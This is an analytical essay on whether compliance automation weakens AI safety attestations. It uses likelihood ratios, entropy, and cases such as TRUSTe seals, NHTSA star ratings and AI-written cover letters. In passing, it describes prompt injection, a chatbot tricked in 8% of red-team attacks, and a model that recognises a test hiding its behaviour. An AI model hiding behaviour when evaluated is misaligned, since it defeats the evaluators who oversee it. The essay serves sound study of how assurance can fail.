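# Will automated tooling drain AI safety attestations of their informational value?

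## What an AI safety attestation is and which parts software can now produce

An AI safety attestation is a claim, made in a statement, report, certificate or label, that an AI system or its developer meets a stated safety standard. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators rely on attestations largely because they can seldom inspect AI systems themselves. Producing one has usually taken days of skilled work. Software can now do much of that work, which raises the question of whether people will still be able to use attestations to judge which systems are safe.

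The vocabulary of attestation comes from older industries. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for testing and certification terms, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that something has met specified requirements. The requirements may be detailed or general, and the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. The company that seeks the attestation is the applicant. The certifier issues it and may be an auditor, a testing laboratory or the applicant itself. An accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial, and its approval is called accreditation. The buyer is anyone who relies on the result, even without paying for it, so a regulator can be a buyer.

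ISO/IEC counts a check as the applicant's own even when an outside consultant carries it out, as long as the applicant controls the consultant. Checks that an applicant runs with software it bought presumably count as its own too.

### Four kinds of attestation

Attestations differ in who vouches and what they vouch for. In a self-declaration, the applicant vouches for itself. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes an example from California. Under rules drawn up for the state's privacy act, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, must assess the risks and send the state a certification and a shortened version of the assessment every year.

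An outside body issues a management system certificate to an organisation. KPMG (2025) announced that its international entity had obtained one under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO publishes the standard but does not issue the certificates. The certificate shows buyers that KPMG has procedures for governing its AI, but it does not measure how any particular model behaves.

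An auditor's report on controls covers the safeguards a company says it operates, over a set period. Accountants who evaluate AI systems mostly borrow the format of SOC reports, their profession's standard reports on service companies, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* explains that the company under examination determines the period, perhaps six months or a year, and may also choose the criteria where no suitable ones exist. A buyer therefore learns little from a clean report without reading the criteria.

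The remaining kind is a test of the system itself. KPMG reports that aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform built by its American firm, went through more than 900 technical tests for the AIUC-1 certificate. The tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The kinds can overlap. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' institute and the company behind AIUC-1 had launched a joint certification.

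### From first draft to signature

Every kind of attestation takes roughly the same work. Someone writes policies and documentation, collects evidence, runs tests, judges the results against the standard, and signs. Compliance automation is software that does any part of this work.

Writing is the easiest part to automate, and a market for it exists. *HelmGuard raises $7.3m to replace compliance paperwork* (Dina, 2026) reports on a London start-up building AI agents to do it. Better evidence of what software can do comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers with no product to sell. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, including a credit scorer and an exam proctor. They instructed it to make a third of the excerpts comply with an article of the EU's AI Act and the rest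 breach one. Three readers with legal training then rated how plausible each excerpt was as something a large European company might give its assessor, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

The excerpts were short and each covered a single article of the Act, so producing them is not the same as forging a whole file. An assessor who asked for source code or staff interviews would also have discovered that there was no code and no staff. But the readers gave the top compliance score in 111 of 360 ratings, all for imaginary systems. An applicant with an unsafe system needs only the compliant version of the document, and a model can write that without any information about the system.

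*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a development pipeline that records evidence on every run: assessment results in a standard format, a list of components, and hashes, which are digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. Teams collect this evidence during their ordinary work, so they no longer have to reconstruct it before an audit. So far, the method has been tested on tabular data and three-dimensional medical-style images, but not on language models.

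Software can automate a safety test only if someone knows how to specify it. *VERA* (2026), a dashboard for assessing language models in light of the AI Act, builds on COMPL-AI, an earlier tool that breaks the Act's principles into eighteen technical requirements. COMPL-AI links twelve of these to public benchmarks, which a computer can run with little supervision. The other six include explainability and corrigibility (roughly, how readily a system accepts correction), and researchers have no agreed technical definition of either.

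Software can now judge compliance documents, a task that once seemed likely to stay human. Marino and colleagues asked ten language models to score their 120 excerpts for compliance from 1 to 5, as the legal readers had done. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the readers' median on all but seven. The readers agreed with one another only moderately, so a model could hardly have done much better. Other models were lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the median reader on 54.2% of the excerpts and below on 1.7%, so nearly all its disagreements favoured the applicant. These models are more than a year old, and better ones have replaced them. But the experiment tested only the judging of documents, and even a perfect judge of documents would pass a well-written description of a system that does not exist.

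Newer tools try to tie the judgement more closely to evidence. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate a regulation into executable code and then question the facts of a case item by item. They report more accurate assessments in privacy scenarios. The tools an ordinary developer finds online are much cruder. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve such tools and collected 48 reports from eight of them, using six invented systems. Some tools did not check what the user typed in, and some reports restated legal duties without naming a next step. The researchers warn that relying on these tools may create a "false sense of compliance". Professional teams seem to know this. According to *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence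 Retrieval* (2026), they use AI assistants for rough drafts and still verify the evidence themselves.

There is also the matter of the pass mark. The AI Act demands "appropriate levels" of robustness, and a computer needs a number. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, who wrote 43 automatic checks for the Act's technical requirements, set the number this way:

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

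Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the robustness that the provider claimed in its own documentation, $\delta$ is the drop it declares tolerable, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose the floor is 80% and providers tolerate a five-point drop. A provider that claimed 95% must reach 90%, while one that claimed 82% need only reach 80%. The provider thus sets part of its own pass mark, and claiming less makes the test easier. Paul and Nandy's safeguard is to record every input so that an assessor can dispute it, which helps if an assessor checks the record.

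Software has changed signing the least. It can fill in the form, but an organisation still issues the statement under its own name and, in ISO/IEC's scheme, can later suspend or withdraw it.

### How much time and money this saves

Most figures for savings come from companies that sell the software. Official estimates of the cost without automation are lower than complaints about regulation might suggest. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system under the AI Act takes up to two and a half days and costs up to EUR 7,500. Rinehart reports that economists working for California estimated the state's risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768, and 18 to 36 hours a year afterwards. Rinehart thinks this is too low. At the market rate for outside consultants, the first year would cost $17,760.

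Paul and Nandy compared manual and automated audits of an advisory chatbot. A team of lawyers and engineers spent 72 hours auditing it by hand and found eight problems. Automatic checks, with people reviewing the flagged failures, found the same eight in 18 hours. Human review took 14 of those hours, so even if producing the evidence had taken no time, about a fifth of the original labour would have remained. The time figure covers one system, the researchers were testing their own tool, and both audits could have missed the same problems.

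One of the eight problems was that nobody had ever tested the chatbot by attacking it. When Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks, 8% got it to give advice it was supposed to refuse. In this case automation exposed a fault that the company's documentation had left out, but the company could instead have bought software to write better documentation.

### Software for applicants and software for certifiers

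The effect of automation on an attestation depends a good deal on whether the applicant or the certifier uses it. Applicants can use it to draft documents, gather evidence and rehearse for the review, which makes requesting an attestation less work. Certifiers can use it to read submissions, rerun tests and flag inconsistencies, which makes checking less work. If only applying gets easier, certifiers face more applications with no more capacity to examine them, but if checking gets easier too, they can examine each one more closely.

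FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services, has tried automating both the production and the review of evidence. AI safety is harder to specify than cloud security, but reading machine-made evidence poses a similar problem in both. FedRAMP (2026) reports that, in a pilot that ran from November 2025 to March 2026, reviews went faster when applicants submitted machine-readable evidence in a consistent format and when assessors had reviewed the code behind the applicants' automatic checks. The assessors liked the pilot but were unsure how deeply they were supposed to test.

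Automation accounts for little of the recent fall in FedRAMP approval times. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that the GSA, the agency in charge, estimates approvals now take about five weeks, down from more than a year. But FedRAMP (2025) gives "under five weeks" as the typical review time on its ordinary route, and GSA (2025) counted only four services approved through the automated pilot in a year with 114 authorisations. A wider overhaul of the programme was under way at the same time.

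### The forecast that compliance will become cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the savings so far are small compared with those to come. They expect AI agents to do more and more of the work people do at a computer. Many of the tasks that AI safety rules might require are work of this kind, so the cost of meeting any fixed set of rules should fall. Their examples include safety benchmarks, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), filing transparency reports and writing to the regulator. The two say they are generally on opposite sides of the dispute over regulating AI, and they are sceptical of vendors' claims about present tools.

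They call their thesis "fairly modest" and name several limits. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, and some red-teaming inherently requires humans. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before distributing a model, software cannot shorten the wait. A firm that puts staff and money into compliance also still gives up other uses of them. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the argument published in Lawfare, adds that the timing is hard to predict.

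Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, had already gone further in *Toward Compliance Zero*, which predicts that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He reasons that compliance is among the simpler, more routine kinds of legal work, and he goes through the AI Act's duties and finds that each can be at least partly automated. He expects some costs to remain from running the agents, from ambiguous rules, and from rules that require people to confer, such as review by a board. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than he does.

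For attestations, how Ohm defines compliance burden matters more than how much of it remains. He counts paperwork and the human judgement that goes into it, but not the cost of changing the product. So on his account, the cost of showing that a system is safe approaches zero, but making it safe may cost as much as ever. A developer that skips the safety work and wants only the paperwork would then pay almost nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier's forecast is less lopsided, since they expect AI to take over some of the safety work as well.

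They also see that an applicant might cheat. They suggest that regulators could treat the proper use of approved compliance software as evidence of compliance, but deny this benefit to firms that feed the software misleading information. They also propose a law that takes effect only once an automatic test exists for the models it covers. In their sample wording, the test must cost no more than $10,000 per model and be wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction.

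### The argument under test

People often compare AI safety attestations to environmental labels, which are said to have multiplied until shoppers could no longer tell labels with strict requirements from meaningless ones. The same could happen to attestations once software lets any developer produce them.

Set out as premises, the argument is this:

1. Software makes attestations cheap to obtain.
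2. The software helps unsafe applicants at least as much as safe ones.
3. Certifiers cannot, or will not, tell safe applicants from unsafe ones.
4. Buyers cannot tell strict attestations from lax ones.

Therefore attestations stop informing.

Cheaper paperwork alone is not enough to support this conclusion. If certifiers catch unsafe applicants, cheaper paperwork only brings them more unsafe applicants to reject, and if buyers know which certifiers are strict, they can ignore the rest. An assessment at EUR 7,500 was also never much of an obstacle to a well-funded developer with an unsafe system. If buyers could learn anything about such developers from attestations before automation, the price of the paperwork can hardly have been the reason.

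## How to measure what an attestation tells a buyer

A buyer can learn something from an attestation only if safe and unsafe systems obtain it at different rates. The true-pass rate is the share of safe applicants that obtain the attestation, and the false-pass rate is the share of unsafe applicants that obtain it. Dividing the true-pass rate by the false-pass rate gives the likelihood ratio, which doctors also use to judge diagnostic tests:

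$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{attested} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{attested} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the initial odds that a system is safe by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after seeing the attestation. A ratio of 1 leaves the buyer's estimate unchanged. The informational value of an attestation is how far seeing it, or finding it missing, should change that estimate. The actual change may differ, because buyers may not know the pass rates and may draw the wrong conclusion.

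### One certificate in three situations

Suppose that 60% of the AI systems on some market are safe and that every developer applies for the same certificate. Out of 1,000 systems, 600 are safe and 400 are not. If 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones pass, 540 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones hold the certificate. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, and a certified system is safe with probability 540/620, or 87%. (In odds, 1.5 to 1 times 4.5 is 6.75 to 1, which is the same 87%.)

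Suppose every developer then gets software that writes the documents a certifier wants to see, while the certifier's methods stay the same. Pass rates might rise to 98% for safe systems and 70% for unsafe ones. The certificate would go to 588 safe systems and 280 unsafe ones, so the ratio of pass rates would drop to 1.4 and the probability that a certified system is safe would drop to 68%. That is not much better than the 60% a buyer would have assumed without a certificate. This is dilution, a fall in the share of certified systems that are safe.

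Suppose the certifier also automates, using software to rerun tests and compare the documents with the system. Safe systems still pass 98% of the time, but unsafe ones pass only 5%, so the ratio of the pass rates is 19.6. Then 588 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones hold the certificate, and a certified system has a 97% chance of being safe.

All these pass rates are invented, but the arithmetic shows why to focus on the false-pass rate. It is the only thing that differs depending on whether the certifier automates, since applying has become equally cheap and safe developers pass equally often in both cases. Raising the true-pass rate has much less effect. An increase from 90% to 98%, with the false-pass rate still at 20%, would lift the ratio only from 4.5 to 4.9.

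A missing certificate is also evidence. Before automation, 380 of the 1,000 systems lack one and 60 of those are safe, so an uncertified system has a 16% chance of being safe. When only applying gets easier, 132 systems lack a certificate and 12 of them are safe, so the chance falls to 9%. A missing certificate is then stronger evidence that a system is unsafe, because safe developers hardly ever fail, even though holding a certificate is weaker evidence of safety. A sensible buyer would still reject the uncertified systems, which are now much rarer, and would examine the certified ones almost as if they had no certificate. If many safe developers never applied, though, a missing certificate would mean much less.

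### Information in bits

The likelihood ratio describes what one result is worth. To compare whole schemes it helps to have an average over systems with and without the certificate. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains how to calculate one for medical tests, and the same method works here. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a system is safe with probability $p$, the entropy is

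$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. At a probability of 60%, it is 0.97 bits. The information in a certificate is the average drop in entropy when the buyer learns whether a system has one. Before automation, the remaining entropy averages 0.58 bits, so the certificate provides about 0.39 bits.

| | Pass rates, safe / unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Safe if certified | Safe if uncertified | Systems without a certificate | Information |
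|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 90% / 20% | 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 38% | 0.39 bits |
| Applying gets easier | 98% / 70% | 1.4 | 68% | 9% | 13% | 0.13 bits |
| Applying gets easier and checking improves | 98% / 5% | 19.6 | 97% | 3% | 39% | 0.77 bits |

So on these numbers automation either destroys two thirds of the information or roughly doubles it.

Measuring information in bits doesn't account for the stakes. Benish points out that the death of a patient with an even chance of survival carries as much information as a fair coin landing heads. An insurer might gain the same 0.39 bits from an attestation about a chatbot that recommends films as from one about a chatbot that recommends drug doses, but care much more about the second.

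Reducing a score to pass or fail also loses information. In Benish's hypothetical example of a medical test with results on a continuous scale, reporting only positive or negative loses about a third of the information. A certifier that publishes scores can therefore give buyers more information than one that publishes only a list of passes.

### Finding the pass rates of a real test

Pass rates for AI attestations are hard to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate them for tests that count harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and an acceptable model one in 2,000. The unsafe model will give no harmful answers on the whole test 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. The acceptable model is therefore only 1.3 times as likely as the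 unsafe one to get a clean result.

If harmful answers are ten times as common in both models, the ratio for a clean result rises to about 14, but even the acceptable model would get one only about 7% of the time. In a market where 60% of models are acceptable, a certificate requiring a clean result would give a buyer about 0.02 bits of information on average, because almost no models would earn it.

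Skilled attackers can find failures that a fixed list of prompts misses. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a safe model is nine times as likely to survive it as an unsafe one. If the campaign also broke 90% of safe models, surviving it would not help a buyer tell the two apart. A buyer therefore can't judge how informative a pass is from an attack success rate alone.

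To estimate how often unsafe models pass, evaluators can run the test on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test catches them. Across nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. The estimate can also be too favourable to the test, since a model that recognises the test may hide behaviour that the known dangerous model revealed. Document reviewers could run a similar check with fictional applications, like those in the experiment by Marino and colleagues.

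Better presentation cannot make up for a weak test. Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that rescoring, combining or reformatting a model's test results cannot add evidence about the model. Software that turns the results into a polished report may make them easier to read, but it gives the buyer no more evidence than the test produced.

The required ratio depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should want odds of at least 100 to 1 that the model is safe. In the 60% example, even the certificate with a ratio of 19.6 brings the odds to only about 29 to 1.

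### A seal that counted against its holders

A ratio can also fall below 1, which makes the attestation evidence against its holder. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this for TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites. For about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, he compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

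SiteAdvisor marked 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site a little less on seeing the seal. Average information in bits would not have revealed the problem, because it is never negative and doesn't show whether the seal makes a site more or less likely to be trustworthy.

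These are shares of all websites, so they depend on who applied as well as on who passed. TRUSTe (2006), replying to an early version of the study, said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification. Unless TRUSTe turned away trustworthy sites more often than untrustworthy ones, untrustworthy sites must have been at least 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to apply.

TRUSTe's price of up to $7,999 a year did not keep untrustworthy sites away. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, charged up to $7,000 and evaluated applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, a ratio of about 2.4. With so few bad sites, the difference is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is negative but also not significant. The comparison is weak evidence that checking applicants mattered more than price.

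TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The objection has some merit, because a site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users take such seals as a sign of general good conduct. TRUSTe also said that FunWebProducts, a toolbar site he had singled out, was on its member list by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman named six near-identical sites that were apparently also there by mistake. Even if all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 4.7% of the seal's holders untrustworthy.

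Operators of complex sites may be more likely to want seals, and SiteAdvisor may find more to flag on those sites, which could also explain the link between seals and lower trustworthiness. When Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, the TRUSTe seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, but less strongly.

Edelman suggests that a seal like this survives because visitors learn slowly. Informed visitors would ignore it, and sites would stop paying for it. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from those companies' reputation. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

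### Popularity, trust, price and improvement

The TRUSTe seal was popular and visitors seem to have trusted it, but neither popularity nor trust measures informational value. Datamation reported that more than 2,400 sites displayed the seal, while BBBOnLine's appeared on only 600 to 700, perhaps because BBBOnLine's reviews took so much labour. TRUSTe advertised that a customer, Realty Tracker, said the seal had built confidence and increased registrations. That may well be true, but it is evidence of what visitors believed about the seal, and they could have been wrong.

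Price is also a poor guide to how much an attestation tells a buyer. For *In Whom We Trust*, Bate, Jin and Mathur (2012) ordered five brand-name drugs from online pharmacies and tested 328 samples against genuine ones. All 253 samples from certified pharmacies were authentic, while 8 of the 75 from uncertified pharmacies failed. Certification therefore appears to have been informative, although the sample of pharmacies was not random and all the failures were Viagra. Pharmacies with an American certificate charged about twice as much as those with only a Canadian or international one, even though every sample from both groups was authentic. Differences in drug prices between countries probably explain much of the gap.

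An attestation can also be informative even if no one acts on it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, concedes that a certificate will be commercially weak unless buyers, regulators and investors use it in their decisions.

Finally, a standard can make systems safer without helping anyone choose between them. TRUSTe said that every site had to change its policies, practices or website before it was certified. If so, the seal may have improved those sites in ways Edelman could not detect, because he did not observe how they would have behaved without it. In the 60% example, suppose a new standard led half of the unsafe developers to fix their systems, and the certifier then passed everyone. 80% of systems would then be safe, but a certificate would not help buyers tell which ones.

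### When everyone passes

Something like this happened with American crash tests. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has tested new cars for consumers since the late 1970s and rates them from one to five stars. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, credits the programme with encouraging manufacturers to build safer cars. But more than 95% of the crash tests in 2004 resulted in four or five stars, and buyers could see few differences between new vehicles.

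By the definition used here, a high star rating had lost most of its informational value. That seems right even though the programme had worked, because when nearly everything on a market is safe, buyers have little uncertainty left for a rating to remove. If 95% of systems were safe, even a perfect certificate could supply only 0.29 bits of information.

A certifier that checks nothing can produce the same run of passes. The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, approved a settlement with TRUSTe over a complaint that the company had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. A visitor could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had rechecked the site. If everyone applies and the certifier passes them all, the ratio is 1 and the certificate supplies no information, whether 60% or nearly all of the systems are safe. The buyer's risk is very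 different in those two markets, but the pass rate is the same, so telling them apart takes a measurement from outside the scheme.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, ran separate side-impact crash tests with a taller barrier that imitated an SUV. It also counted head injuries, which NHTSA left out of its side-impact stars. Of the 27 vehicles that the institute gave its lowest rating, 21 had four or five stars from NHTSA. Cars had improved on what NHTSA measured, but buyers who cared about head injuries still had a lot to find out. A likelihood ratio always depends on how "safe" is defined, and TRUSTe and Edelman were also arguing about that definition.

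In 2024, NHTSA decided to add ratings for pedestrian protection and more driver-assistance technologies, but it later postponed them by a model year (NHTSA, 2025). In *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, the National Consumers League called the stars "a mere participation trophy".

### When only experts can read the label

Some attestations are useful only to people who know how to read them, such as an insurer's engineer who studies the criteria behind an auditor's report. An attestation's informational value therefore depends partly on the buyer.

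Expertise can also reduce how much a buyer learns from an attestation, because it may repeat what the buyer already knows. In Benish's example, two tests for blood clots in the leg supply 0.11 and 0.13 bits separately but only 0.20 bits together. An insurer that has run its own tests on an AI system may likewise learn less from a certificate than a buyer who has run none.

Experts can pass on what they learn, but ordinary buyers still have to look it up. GAO notes that *Consumer Reports* and *The Car Book* use NHTSA's results in their own ratings and reach more people than NHTSA does directly. Bate and colleagues surveyed people who had signed up with a group campaigning on drug prices, and 41% of those who bought medicines online said they checked with a certifier. The other 59% bought prescription drugs online, mostly from abroad, without checking.

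## Attestations that inform because they are costly

TRUSTe's seal was probably a sign that a site was less trustworthy, because untrustworthy sites were keener to apply for it. But applicants' choices can also help buyers. If unsafe developers would lose more than they gain from an attestation, only safe ones will hold it, even if nobody checks the evidence. Such an attestation is a costly signal, an action that is informative because good applicants lose less or gain more from it than bad ones.

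### Spence's model

The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an economics paper about hiring. An employer cannot see how productive applicants will be, but can see things they have chosen, such as their education. Spence argues that a signal like education can distinguish applicants only if it costs the more productive ones less, whether in money, time or effort. If the cost is the same for everyone, all applicants make the same choice, because the reward is the same too.

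In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. Education then raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers will skip it if $y^*$ is more than 1, and more productive workers will get it if $y^*/2$ is less than 1. So employers will find that their beliefs were right whenever

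$$1 < y^* < 2$$

The education doesn't have to teach anyone anything. Any threshold in this range separates the two groups perfectly, but a threshold of 1.9 costs the productive workers far more than one of 1.1 and gives employers no extra information. Making an attestation more expensive therefore doesn't in itself make it more informative.

Spence adds that education can signal one kind of ability but not another, because its cost may be related to only one. Compliance paperwork may work the same way. If well-organised companies find it easy, completing it is good evidence that a company is well organised but perhaps poor evidence that its models are safe.

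### Which cost falls

Suppose a certificate is worth 100 to any developer, and the certifier gives it to anyone who submits the required evidence. The paperwork costs every applicant 30. Meeting the standard costs another 10 if the developer's system is already safe and 110 if it is unsafe. A developer with a safe system gains 60 by applying, while one with an unsafe system would lose 40. Only developers with safe systems apply, so buyers can rely on the certificate.

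| What changes | Gain to a safe developer that meets the standard | Gain to an unsafe developer | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | −40 | Safe developers |
| Paperwork falls to 2 | 88 | −12 | Safe developers |
| Paperwork falls to 2, fabricating evidence costs 5 | 88 | 93 | Everyone |
| Paperwork stays at 30, fabricating evidence costs 5 | 60 | 65 | Everyone |
| Paperwork falls to 2, making an unsafe system safe costs 60 | 88 | 38 | Everyone, and all the systems are safe |

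Cutting the cost of paperwork to 2 changes nothing for buyers. But if an unsafe developer can fabricate the evidence for 5, it gains by applying for a certificate worth 100, even if the paperwork still costs 30. Once everyone applies, buyers can't use the certificate to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. Buyers who notice will stop paying for it, so its value will soon fall below 100.

The last row is closer to what O'Keefe and Frazier expect, where AI takes over some of the safety work as well as the paperwork. Every developer holds a certificate there too, but only because the unsafe ones have fixed their systems.

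Paperwork that costs every developer the same amount can still deter unsafe ones from applying. Suppose a certificate is worth 100 to an unsafe developer and fabrication costs 80. The developer would lose 10 by applying if paperwork cost 30, but gain 18 if it cost 2. Cheaper paperwork can also make certificates more informative. A small, safe developer that values a certificate at only 35 would not apply if the total cost were 40, but would if it were 12. When more safe developers apply, a missing certificate is stronger evidence that a system is unsafe.

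How informative a certificate is also depends on how much it is worth to its holder. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) sets out the condition for a label to distinguish work made by people from fakes: faking the label must cost more than the premium it earns, and honest proof must cost less. According to the paper, the premium should rise as AI output spreads, so verification has to keep making fakes more expensive. Similarly, regulators or insurers could make a safety attestation more valuable by requiring it, and unsafe developers would then be willing to spend more on faking it.

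### What happened to cover letters

Some of the best evidence on what happens when software makes a signal easier to produce comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score letters on nine questions, giving most weight to how well a letter responded to the particular job. Letters that a worker had copied almost whole from another application got no credit for tailoring. This information was useful to employers because, as Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, about 60 applications arrive within a few minutes, which makes it hard to tell who is good.

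Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $25.67. (Prices ranged from $30 to $250.) Between late March and July 2024, it helped only as much as lowering the price by $14.85.

The letters had been informative even though workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing. Those who took longer wrote better-tailored letters and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the 2024 data, time spent still predicted a good result, but the letter's score no longer did, even though scores varied more than before. Those data cover only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out a link between score and result as strong as the earlier one.

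Galdin and Silbert also used the data from before ChatGPT to model the market, then simulated that market without letters. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers had little except price to go on. These figures are simulated results, not observed changes in hiring. The simulation removes everything employers could learn from letters, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight.

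Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the site gave workers on some of its paid plans a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. Employers could not see who had used it. The researchers collected 5.8 million bids from January to September of that year and measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously sent generic letters.

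After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (employers getting in touch to talk) fell by 52%. Some of this may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The correlation fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used other AI tools. But since employers couldn't tell which workers had tailored their own letters, those workers probably gained less from it too. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who had not.

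Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or the pay. That doesn't contradict the simulation, because a less able worker can still complete a job, and the data cover only the first five months. Their callback figures also measure how employers reacted to letters, not how informative the letters were. Galdin and Silbert's ratings of finished jobs come closer to measuring informational value.

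### When AI help preserves a signal

Columbia Business School reports that in experiments on hiring and start-up investing, applicants' access to generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. But *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), the paper on those experiments, also shows in a model that AI can reduce evaluators' mistakes. The effect depends on how AI changes experts' signals compared with those of non-experts. A tool that mainly helped experts would make them easier to recognise.

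*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) also models the company that sells the AI assistance. In the model, applicants of high or low ability produce a document with or without AI. They can also supply a limited amount of evidence that is harder for AI to replace, such as a supervised work trial. The assessor can't see who used AI. Weaker applicants save more effort by using it, but they still need more effort than stronger applicants to edit its output.

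Stronger applicants may still stand out, but they need a more impressive document to do so because imitation has become easier. The signal then remains informative, but people can be worse off because the extra work can exceed the work AI saves. In other cases, the two groups submit the same document and the assessor can't tell them apart. This can happen when the weaker applicants buy help, the stronger ones write by hand, and standing out would take the stronger ones more effort than it is worth to them. In intermediate cases, only some of the weaker applicants submit the same document as the stronger ones, so the signal remains partly informative.

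Which of these happens depends partly on how the seller charges. The tool saves weaker applicants more effort, so they are the first to find a membership fee worth paying. If several companies offer the same tool, competition removes the fee. Stronger applicants can then always improve a document with less effort than weaker ones, and the signal fully reveals ability. A monopolist may earn more by selling to weaker applicants and hiding the difference between them and stronger ones. If the market for compliance software works like this, the best customers of a vendor with few rivals might be the developers with the least safety work to show.

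In the model, requiring more hard evidence can backfire because the seller may switch from stronger customers to weaker ones. But once the hard evidence is enough to deter imitation by itself, the groups separate no matter how easy the documents become to produce.

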